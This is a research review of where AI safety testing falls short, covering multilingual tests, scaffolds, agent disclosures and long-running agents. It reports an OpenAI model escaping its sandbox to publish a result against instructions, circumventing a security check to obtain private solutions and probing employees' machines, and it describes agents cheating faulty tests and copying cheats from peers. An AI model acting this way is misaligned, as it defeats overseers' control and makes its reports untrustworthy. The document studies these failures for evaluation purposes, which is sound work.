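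A large *τ* marks a prompt that goes wrong in one language for no general reason, so researchers can examine it for a specific cause. Bad translation explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, but it produced some of the most extreme cases. One translator had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", and a model that explains how to warm up a car may be marked as unsafe despite doing nothing wrong. Native speakers rated 945 of the translated prompts and found noticeable problems in 11%, although MultiJail's translations had been presented as the work of native translators.

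Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations of models from five companies and found that, surprisingly, 22 failed more often in English than in any other language. Most models were tested at several randomness settings, so the 22 configurations represent fewer models, and 16 of them come from just four versions of Grok. Still, Grok failed in 22.0% of responses in English and 12.3% in Bengali, and poor understanding doesn't explain the difference. Only 2.2% of the responses the researchers audited showed a failure to understand the request, and after correcting for these, English was still 6 to 9 percentage points worse than the low-resource languages. OpenAI's models often followed the expected pattern, failing most in Swahili or Javanese. On a second benchmark, 22 of 53 configurations also did worst in English. The researchers have no explanation for why English was so often the worst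 language. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will be either safer or less safe in other languages than it is in English.

They also ran each prompt ten times. In low-resource languages, models more often refused the same prompt on some attempts and complied on others. A test that runs each prompt once, as both joint exercises did, will be least reliable in those languages.

### Refusing and failing to answer

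A model that can't understand a harmful request can't do much to help with it, so it may score as safe. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish this lack of understanding from safety. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help. The model first decided whether to fetch the page and then, if it had, what to answer. The requests came in seven languages, but the page was always in English.

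Models fetched the page for 46.9% of the harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the other six languages. The researchers also tried harmless requests, to check whether the models were just fetching more pages of every kind. In one low-resource language, four closed-weight models fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests, the same as in English, but for 73.3% of harmful ones, up from 39.1% in English. These models were therefore worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in that language. Translation errors explain little of the increase in harmful fetches. Across all ten models, the average increase in that language was 27.5 points, and it was still 23.3 points when the researchers kept only the requests whose translations passed their strictest check.

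Once the models had fetched a page, the rate of harmful answers from the four closed-weight models rose from 46.5% in English to 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi. The rate for the four smallest open-weight models fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the low-resource languages, mainly on requests they had failed to understand. The researchers also had these small models answer in Chinese or Hindi and audited a sample of the harmless replies. Only 40.0% were real refusals, while in 51.5% the model cited the language as the problem or produced something unusable.

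This supports the Canadian team's suspicion about Farsi. It also suggests that language gaps may differ in frontier models, which understand widely spoken languages well, so poor language skills rarely stop them from complying. None of the ten models is a current frontier system, so this is a guess. Weaker safety training seems to best explain the closed-weight models' results, since they complied more even though they could understand the request. But the evidence is indirect, because neither Nawal and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues varied how much safety training a model had received in each language.

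### When the judge misreads the language

Most large tests rely on an LLM judge, which can be less reliable in some languages than in others. In the ten-language exercise, Vij and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of human graders. The two disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including Swahili and Malay, they disagreed on no more than 5%. A developer would not have predicted this from the amount of training text in each language, since Japanese has far more than Swahili. If every disagreement in Japanese had gone the same way, the judge's score would have been off by about 19 points, more than the gap between English and the worst language in the human results.

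The judge's most common mistake, which also occurred in English, was to pass a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. Other mistakes were specific to a language. Farsi speakers may find a blunt refusal rude, so the models often explained themselves before declining, and the judge missed refusals that didn't come at the start. The judge also failed a Farsi story about a man with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but passed the English version, in which the man had a Western name. In French, a model that was supposed to keep the password "Delta012" secret said that it could not reveal the password but that it was not "Delta012", and the judge accepted the answer.

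Judging agents' work was harder still. Seah and colleagues used two automated judges. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human graders on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%, with the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Both judges were generally more lenient than people but stricter in Mandarin, so testers can't correct the scores by subtracting the same amount in every language.

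Newer judges do better. GPT-5.2, which Zhang and colleagues used, gave the same safe-or-unsafe verdict as their two human evaluators on 93–97% of a sample of 300 responses. Native speakers checked the responses in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but for the other languages the evaluators relied on Google Translate, which can remove the subtleties that judges get wrong. In an audit of 185 responses, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that two judges agreed with people more often about whether a model had refused than about whether it had given unsafe help. The forum recommends checking the judge separately in every language and reporting how often raters disagree.

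### What a translated test leaves out

A perfectly translated prompt can still test the wrong thing, even when a native speaker grades the response. The Canadian team translated its Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but graded the responses from the point of view of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so there was no harm for the model to refuse.

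The same problem can arise with far more dangerous subjects. A vague answer about obtaining biological materials may not help an attacker much in a country that controls access to them. The forum points out that the same answer could help considerably in a country without such controls. A test written for the first country would record the answer as low-risk in both.

Idiom can change how threatening a request sounds. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to review 30 prompts that were perfectly translated but had an extreme *τ*. The speakers found a cultural mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to the FBI, American social security numbers or a racial slur specific to the United States. Some prompts kept their literal meaning but sounded less threatening or oddly formal. The sample shows that such mismatches occur, but it is too small to show how much they matter overall.

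People also write differently from translators. The Canadian team translated its prompts into formal Farsi, which differs substantially from what Iranians would type to a chatbot. Hindi speakers mix in English words, and many write Hindi in the Latin alphabet. Cantonese has no standard written form, and one model in the joint test answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English. Safety advice in English is of little use to someone who can't read it, even if the grader marks the answer as safe.

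Dialect and spelling also affect the filters that developers put around a released model. Sabadin and colleagues describe research on classifiers that were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. They tested whether five open moderation systems could distinguish hateful messages from harmless ones with similar wording in eleven languages. The systems did worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. Testers who count only false alarms can easily miss this, because a filter that barely works in a language may flag few messages of any kind, leaving its users unprotected.

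Local people can find problems that translated prompts would not reveal. Singapore's media regulator organised a challenge in which over 350 participants from nine Asian countries got language models to produce more than 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. For the agent test, Kenya wrote its own fraud tasks. When the Singapore team translated these into Hindi, it replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with the Indian one Airtel Money, because a scam has to involve a service that people use.

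Locally written prompts have no English version to compare against. If a model fails more often on a set of Kenyan prompts than on a set of American ones, the cause may be the language or the Kenyan prompts may be harder. Translated prompts allow that comparison but leave out any harm that has no English counterpart. Zhang and colleagues know of no benchmark that is both locally written and comparable across languages, so for now a developer needs one set of prompts to compare languages and another to find what can go wrong in each.

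## Which tools and product settings are missing from the tests?

A company that builds a product on a model usually writes a system prompt for it, and may add a memory of earlier conversations or access to files, a web browser, staff email accounts or other companies' tools. These additions change the text the model receives and the actions it can take, but not the model itself. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents, therefore tests a combination of a model, a scaffold and an environment.

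The number of combinations grows quickly with each added setting. A product with ten features that a customer can switch on or off would have 2^10, or 1,024, versions. With a choice of five models and four scaffolds, it would have 20,480, and running 300 tests on each would take over six million runs. The list of tools isn't fixed either. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that 20 of 30 prominent agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for plugging in new tools. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark designed for comparing scaffolds, covers just 14 pairings of a model with a scaffold, yet running its 128 cases three times on each pairing takes 5,376 runs.

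This matters because some additions change the safety results a great deal, though others have little effect.

### The same model in the app and on the API

The simplest setting to add to the tests is a system prompt, such as the one on claude.ai. Anthropic tests the model with harmful requests, and also with sensitive but harmless requests to check that it doesn't refuse too often. The table gives the single-message results from the Claude Opus 5 system card.

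| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, API | The same, claude.ai | Refusals of harmless requests, API | The same, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |

On claude.ai, Opus 5's failure rate on harmful requests was 60% lower than on the API, but the model refused five times as many harmless ones. Opus 4.8 did better than Sonnet 5 on the API but worse on claude.ai, and both differences are well outside the margins of error. In whole conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 scored 21 points higher on claude.ai.

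Anthropic attributes the gap to the safety instructions in the system prompt, but some of it could come from "thinking", in which the model reasons before it answers. Opus 5 on claude.ai always has thinking on, while the API results combine runs with and without it. In either case, the product setting changed the result, and other companies' products match neither the API tests nor claude.ai. A shop's system prompt, for example, might describe its returns policy at length and never mention self-harm.

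### Scaffolds and answer formats

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models largely the same questions with and without a scaffold. The models were the February 2026 versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Four benchmarks covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy, and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Gringras scored 60,112 responses.

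Gringras compared a baseline, in which the model answered in a single API call, with three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model worked in a loop of up to five rounds and could use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first copy could revise it once. In map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, separate calls answered the parts, and a final call combined the answers.

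| Share of safe responses | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four benchmarks | 75.9% | 75.1% | 75.0% | 68.6% |
| Misconceptions | 83.5% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 64.2% |
| Sycophancy, five models | 33.8% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 34.2% |
| Sycophancy, Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| Sycophancy, Llama 4 | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |

On average, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold made almost no difference, while map-reduce produced one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions. But the effects differed greatly between models. With map-reduce, Opus 4.6 became much more sycophantic and Llama 4 much less, so map-reduce appeared to have no effect on sycophancy on average. That average would not help a company that uses one of these models.

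Part of the damage from map-reduce came from missing answer options. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when a model split up a question, it usually left the options out of the separate calls. On a set of 200 questions, Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers directly and 157 with map-reduce, but 186 once Gringras put the options back. Llama 4 fell from 158 to 143 and stayed at 143 with the options restored, so missing options can't be the whole explanation.

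Gringras then tested the answer format separately. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. In the open-ended version, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% and the share of unbiased answers from 94.3% to 99.2%, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in the multiple-choice version and Opus 4.6 in the open-ended one. A program read off the multiple-choice answers while an LLM judge graded most of the open-ended ones, so some of these gaps may come from the grading. Still, a format effect of 5 to 20 points is at least comparable to the average effect of the worst scaffold, and readers can't tell its size from a single score.

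The wording of the instructions inside a scaffold also affected accuracy. In a follow-up experiment, every version of the scaffold made the same four calls, but some told the model to look harder for bias. With the most aggressive wording, accuracy on the bias questions fell by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and by 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2. The models more often answered that a question couldn't be decided, even when the passage contained the answer.

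The scaffolds were simple, with no web browser or real accounts, and the models answered questions rather than taking actions. ReAct's small average effect is therefore weak reassurance for a company that connects a model to its payment system. Gringras also built the tests largely with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. With that model excluded, map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points.

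### Chemistry agents

Specialised scaffolds can have much larger effects. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent the same 50 harmful chemistry requests, such as how to make a compound more toxic, to each of five scaffolds designed for scientific research and to the bare models. A request counted as a failure if at least one of three responses gave harmful help. The table shows how many percentage points each scaffold added to the failure rate when the researchers asked directly, without any trick.

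| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the 50 requests when tested alone and on 72% when run inside DrugAgent. A test of the bare model would have missed this increase, which is too large to dismiss easily. Most of the small changes in failure rate are not meaningful, because a single request accounts for 2 points.

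The newest model, GPT-6 Luna, looks much better on direct requests, where no scaffold raised its failure rate. But an automated attacker that kept rewording the requests succeeded on 2% of them against the bare model and on 8–30% when the model was in a scaffold. The researchers ran this expensive test only once, and they don't yet know whether the instructions, the tools or the repeated calls are responsible for the increase. An LLM judge graded all the answers, and the researchers want experts to check whether the harmful ones were chemically correct.

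Coding agents also vary in how well they resist attacks. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), two models in the same scaffold each completed 97.2% of the tasks that measured plain competence, but the success rates of attacks on them differed by 39.3 percentage points. The choice of scaffold also affected safety more in stronger models than in weaker ones. If this holds more widely, testing models without a scaffold will become less informative as models improve, although GPT-6 Luna's results on direct requests suggest that better training can counteract this.

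### Which tools developers do test

Developers already test the most common tool settings. For Opus 5, Anthropic tested whether people could misuse the model through Claude Code, its coding agent, and through a computer the model controls. It also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. These tests cover coding, computer use and browsing, and the attackers adapt their methods to the model. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in all three settings.

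The Opus 5 system card's chapter on agent safety has no separate heading for memory, or for agents connected to a company's email and customer records. Some of the tests may include these, so the gap is in what Anthropic reports and not necessarily in what it tests. The chapter on capabilities covers more kinds of work, including office documents, legal tasks and tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol. For some settings, the card therefore reports how capable Opus 5 is but gives no separate safety score.

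OpenAI and Google have also published safety documents for particular agents. Staufer and colleagues list OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which together cover browsing, coding and computer control. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT Agent for policy violations, jailbreaks, invented facts, and help with weapons and cyberattacks. Both companies have released newer models since these 2025 products. Staufer and colleagues found public information on only one of eight safety topics for the agent from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Some other Chinese developers have published papers on how well their agents use a computer.

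### What the AI Agent Index found

Most companies that sell agents did not train the model inside them. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents as they stood on December 31, 2025, and nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Only four had their own system card: the three from OpenAI and Google, plus Claude Code. The researchers found no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23.

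The *2025 AI Agent Index* looked for information on eight safety topics, including safety evaluations, sandboxing and known incidents. It found none for 66% of these fields among enterprise agents, which automate business tasks, 60% among browser agents and 44% among chat agents with tools. These are the revised figures from the version presented at a conference in June 2026. A University of Cambridge press release from February 2026, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gave slightly different figures, in which browser agents had the highest share of missing information, at 64%.

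A field may be blank even if someone ran a test, because the researchers used only public documents, in English and Mandarin. For example, an outside firm tested the security of HubSpot's agent builder for businesses, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. A company may also keep a test secret because publishing it would help attackers. The researchers marked a field "None found" when they found nothing and "None" when they confirmed there was nothing. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies replied with substantive comments.

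Even so, the blanks matter to anyone deciding whether to rely on an agent, because an unpublished test can't inform that decision. Claude Code had information in all eight fields, so full disclosure is possible. Some tests of enterprise agents may also never have been run, because no single company is in a good position to test the whole system. For HubSpot's agent, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the software around it, and the customer supplies the task. HubSpot can't foresee every task, and the customer can't inspect the model.

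The concentration on three model families lets outside evaluators study a few models closely and expect many products to benefit. But the results from Gringras and from Lee and colleagues suggest that evaluators would still have to test the important products separately.

### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety benchmarks describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do, often with a list of answers to choose from. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that these answers are poor evidence of how an agent would act.

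One example concerns an AI system working inside a company. In the questionnaire version, the model reads a short paragraph saying that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. A real agent would see a fire safety policy, chat messages about lunch, a cheerful email about an upgrade and a folder of deployment files. It would have to notice without prompting that the upgrade meant its own replacement, and it could do anything its tools allowed rather than choose between two options.

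One argument against relying on questionnaires is that an agent differs from a model answering questions in what it reads, what it can do, how its surroundings respond and how it processes information. A questionnaire could predict the agent's behaviour only if these differences mattered little and the model knew how it would behave and reported it accurately. Answering an ethical question well also doesn't require the same skills or restraint as behaving well during a messy task.

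A defender of questionnaires can reply that they don't need to resemble real life. Psychologists accept personality questionnaires for people when the answers correlate with behaviour, even though those don't resemble real life either. There is some evidence for a similar correlation in language models. Gringras cites SafetyBench, which found that models that did better on multiple-choice safety questions also wrote safer responses. Questionnaires are also cheap enough to cover thousands of situations, which would be very difficult with realistic agent tests.

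This is a good reply, but the correlation it needs is with actions, and SafetyBench compared one kind of text with another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young themselves concede that the question is still open. A developer could settle it for a particular model by presenting the same situations both as questions and as tasks with working tools. Until then, a good questionnaire score is better used to choose what to test next than to declare an agent safe. (Questionnaires remain perfectly suitable for other purposes, such as finding out whether a model can predict people's moral judgments.)

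### Reading the logs

Realistic agent tests can mislead too, because most report only whether the agent completed the task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should also read the logs, which record what the agent received, did and produced. They examined hundreds of logs and collected findings from other evaluators.

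Some scores were too high because agents had found the answers in online blogs, copied a fix from the project's own history or changed the code that graded them. Other scores were too low. In an airline customer-service benchmark, errors and ambiguities in the tasks led evaluators to understate the reliability of leading agents by nearly 50%. Agents had to succeed on all five attempts at a task, so one faulty attempt made them fail the whole task. Evaluators had also counted refusals as failures, which can make a cautious model look incapable.

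Several findings bear directly on whether results carry over to real products:

- About half of the software fixes that passed a well-known coding benchmark were not good enough for the project's maintainers to accept.
- Pop-ups and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, stopped web agents whose other abilities had improved.
- When a developer trained a model further, its performance in open-source scaffolds sometimes got worse.
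- Conflicting instructions from the benchmark, the scaffold and the system prompt caused some failures.

Evaluators can also find harm in the logs that the final score doesn't show. Some customer-service agents refunded or charged more than double the correct amount. A coding agent that destroys someone's work by deleting a branch of the project gets the same score of zero as one that fails because of a typing error.

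Better benchmarks could prevent some of these problems by removing leaked answers and deducting points for deleting files. But Kirgis and colleagues argue that designers can't anticipate every shortcut, and that more capable agents will probably find more of them. That seems right, though better benchmarks and log reading work well together, because each problem found in a log can become an automatic check in the next version of the benchmark. Agents can also produce far more text than people can read, so evaluators use language models to search it, and those make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues accept this but point out that reading existing logs costs much less than running more tests.

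A more basic limit is that log analysis covers only tests that somebody ran. A developer might find in the airline logs that an agent ignores a rule about refunds, and could reasonably suspect that it would ignore other rules. But those logs can't show what the agent would do with a hospital's patient records.

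## What do short tests miss about agents that run for hours or days?

Evaluators can't learn from the logs of a one-hour test what the agent would have done in its tenth hour. Long-running agents take many actions on a task over hours or days with little human input, and some companies already rely on them heavily. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that Codex, the company's agent that began as a coding tool, accounted for 99.8% of weekly model output inside the company by June 2026.

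### Task length in tests and in real use

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, which gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and pays skilled people to attempt most of the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, not how long the model can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so an "eight-hour" test may last only an hour or two.

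Few of the tasks are long even by that measure. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated most of the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would hardly change the estimated speed of progress. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update added tasks that take people far longer, and more open-ended ones.

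Results on short tasks are a poor guide to performance on long ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

Safety tests are harder to compare with real work than ability tests are, because developers often describe them by the number of tasks, such as Anthropic's 112 computer-use tasks. That number doesn't show how long each task ran.

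Many users give agents long tasks. By May 2026, 70.2% of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% had made one that would take more than eight. These figures count users, so most requests may still be short. A language model estimated the lengths, which OpenAI treats as a rough guide. In OpenAI's public code repository for Codex, the research group Epoch AI found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced work that would take a person more than 24 hours unaided.

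Much of this work runs in parallel. The heaviest 1% of Codex users at OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still involved at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November figures, which show agents finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such in-house data with estimates of how the same models would do on METR's tasks. At an 80% success rate, the estimated benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are rough because the benchmark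 figures are extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, but METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

Tests differ from real work in more than length. METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, while real work depends on earlier conversations and on code that someone else wrote years ago. Real work also involves people who change their minds halfway through. A test that doesn't include them can't measure whether an agent will accept a correction in its fifth hour of work.

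### The long-running model at OpenAI

In spring 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The company had designed this general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods, and gave staff limited, monitored access to it. The model then misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-release tests had not caught, as the company described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026).

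One failure occurred while the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. When it found a real improvement, it had conflicting instructions about where to post it. OpenAI had told it to post results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission. The model followed the contest's instructions. Earlier models had given up when they met the sandbox's restrictions, but this one spent about an hour finding a way past them and then published the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it.

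In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to get their private solutions from the system that ran the evaluation. A security check blocked the first attempt. The model then took several steps to get around the check, and it openly stated this purpose both to the user and in its reasoning.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long runs, and made it easier for users to see what the model was doing. The older controls had mostly checked one action at a time. A new monitor reviews the whole run, and can pause the session and alert the user.

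To check these safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but that was partly luck, because some of the missed actions happened to fail. In one case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines, but couldn't. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

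OpenAI then restored limited access and, after several weeks, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. But the size of the improvement is unclear, because OpenAI published no failure rates from before or after the changes and a replayed run may not repeat the original behaviour. On the day the account appeared, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In its September account, OpenAI did not make clear whether this model was one of those agents.

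OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. That is surely right, but its tests were also designed for models that work over shorter periods. The contest was itself an internal evaluation, but of ability, not safety. A long safety test with a working sandbox might well have revealed the same persistence before staff began using the model.

### How risk builds up during a run

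The more actions an agent takes, the more chances it has to fail. If every action has the same chance *p* of failure, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 0.01%, this gives about 0.1% for ten actions and about 9.5% for a thousand.

Short tests are not enough because an agent's chance of failure at each action depends on what has already happened. If the chance were the same at every action, an evaluator could run either 3,000 tasks of ten actions each or 30 tasks of a thousand. Both would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and the evaluator could use the formula to convert one result into the other.

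Short tests can miss what a persistent model does after it meets a restriction. Older models usually stopped and returned to the user, but a persistent model may treat the restriction as another problem to solve and make many attempts. OpenAI's model took an hour to get out of its sandbox, so a 30-minute test would have recorded no escape.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, much as chatbots' safeguards can weaken in long conversations. An agent may follow a rule such as "post only on Slack" at its tenth action but forget it by its nine-hundredth. Training reduced the problem, so it isn't inherent to long tasks.

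Some failures result only from a combination of actions. In the case of the private solutions, each step could look acceptable by itself, but together the steps led to something the user would not have approved. An evaluator who grades each action separately could combine the failure rates correctly and still miss this kind of failure.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much the independence assumption matters. In the second column, every action carries a risk of 0.01%. In the third, a tenth of tasks carry a risk of 0.1% per action and the rest carry none, which gives the same average. In the last, the risk starts at 0.01% and rises by 0.01 percentage points every 250 actions.

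| Actions in the run | Constant risk | Risk concentrated in a tenth of tasks | Risk that rises during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.95% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10% | almost 100% |

The 9.5% falls if risk is concentrated in some runs, because the same number of failures then occurs in fewer runs, and a run that goes wrong is likely to go wrong more than once. METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours provide some evidence that tasks differ in this way. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. That evidence is about competence, but safety failures may well cluster too, since only some tasks give an agent a reason to break a rule.

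Persistence and forgotten instructions would both make the risk rise, which pushes the figure up. Only measurement can show which effect is larger. OpenAI's experience suggests that underestimation is the greater danger when scaling up from short tests. The three columns are identical at ten actions, so a developer could run any number of ten-action tests without learning which column describes its model.

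### Cheating that spreads between agents

The calculation also treats each agent as working alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when agents can see one another's work. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing special code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the answer the faulty test expected.

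Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record had any entries. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members whose instructions left it out.

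Among agents who could see an accepted cheat by a teammate, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Agents seem to learn from the record both what the system permits and a method that works.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In smaller teams, 82% of agents cheated after such a warning if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat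 had no label.

In one experiment, agents solved a problem and then, in the same conversation, a second one with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The influence therefore seems to come mostly from the conversation history, which a long-running agent keeps but a new test run doesn't have.

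These percentages don't predict how often agents would cheat in real use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The spread of cheating also varied. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, so good training may prevent the effect. But in a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

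The experiments are still strong evidence that a test of single agents can miss a large effect, because the same model with the same rule behaved so differently alongside other agents. The effect appeared even though Vaid's agents had at most 20 tool calls each, so simply making single-agent tests longer would not have revealed it. Agents from different companies also already build on one another's work. After OpenAI's model made its unauthorised contest submission, Opus 4.7 found the submission during an outside company's test, adopted its method and credited the source. Opus 4.7 did nothing wrong there, but a bad method could spread the same way.

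### How well longer tests represent real use

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies related to loss of control, which it defines as developers losing the ability to reliably predict or steer a system. The studies covered eight properties, such as strategic deception, reward hacking and self-preservation. Three raters judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and had findings that would carry over to real use.

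No study got the top rating for how well its results carry over to real use. Some studies covered several properties and so received more than one rating. Of the 25 ratings, 24 were "proceed with caution" and one was "insufficient". Uuk and colleagues accept that the two METR studies of long tasks in the group show agents completing technical work alone, but not that the ability extends to very different and more dangerous work. Both studies of self-preservation put models into a sudden, obvious crisis. Neither tested slower behaviour, such as gathering resources or acting well in advance to avoid a shutdown, which would take a long run to appear.

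The review concludes overall that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. Tests with low marks for realism could just as easily understate the danger as exaggerate it. The ratings are also subjective, and under stricter scoring most of the properties would drop to "speculative".

The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and some of its findings are dated. It found that the evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about themselves and their circumstances, but Claude Mythos 5.2, a much newer model, often treated its audits as tests. Uuk and colleagues also left out most blog posts and most studies of a single model, so an account like OpenAI's from July would probably not have qualified, even though it describes a model that people were using.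 They doubt that anyone could responsibly run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous properties. For example, a convincing test of whether a model can copy itself across the internet would have to let it try.

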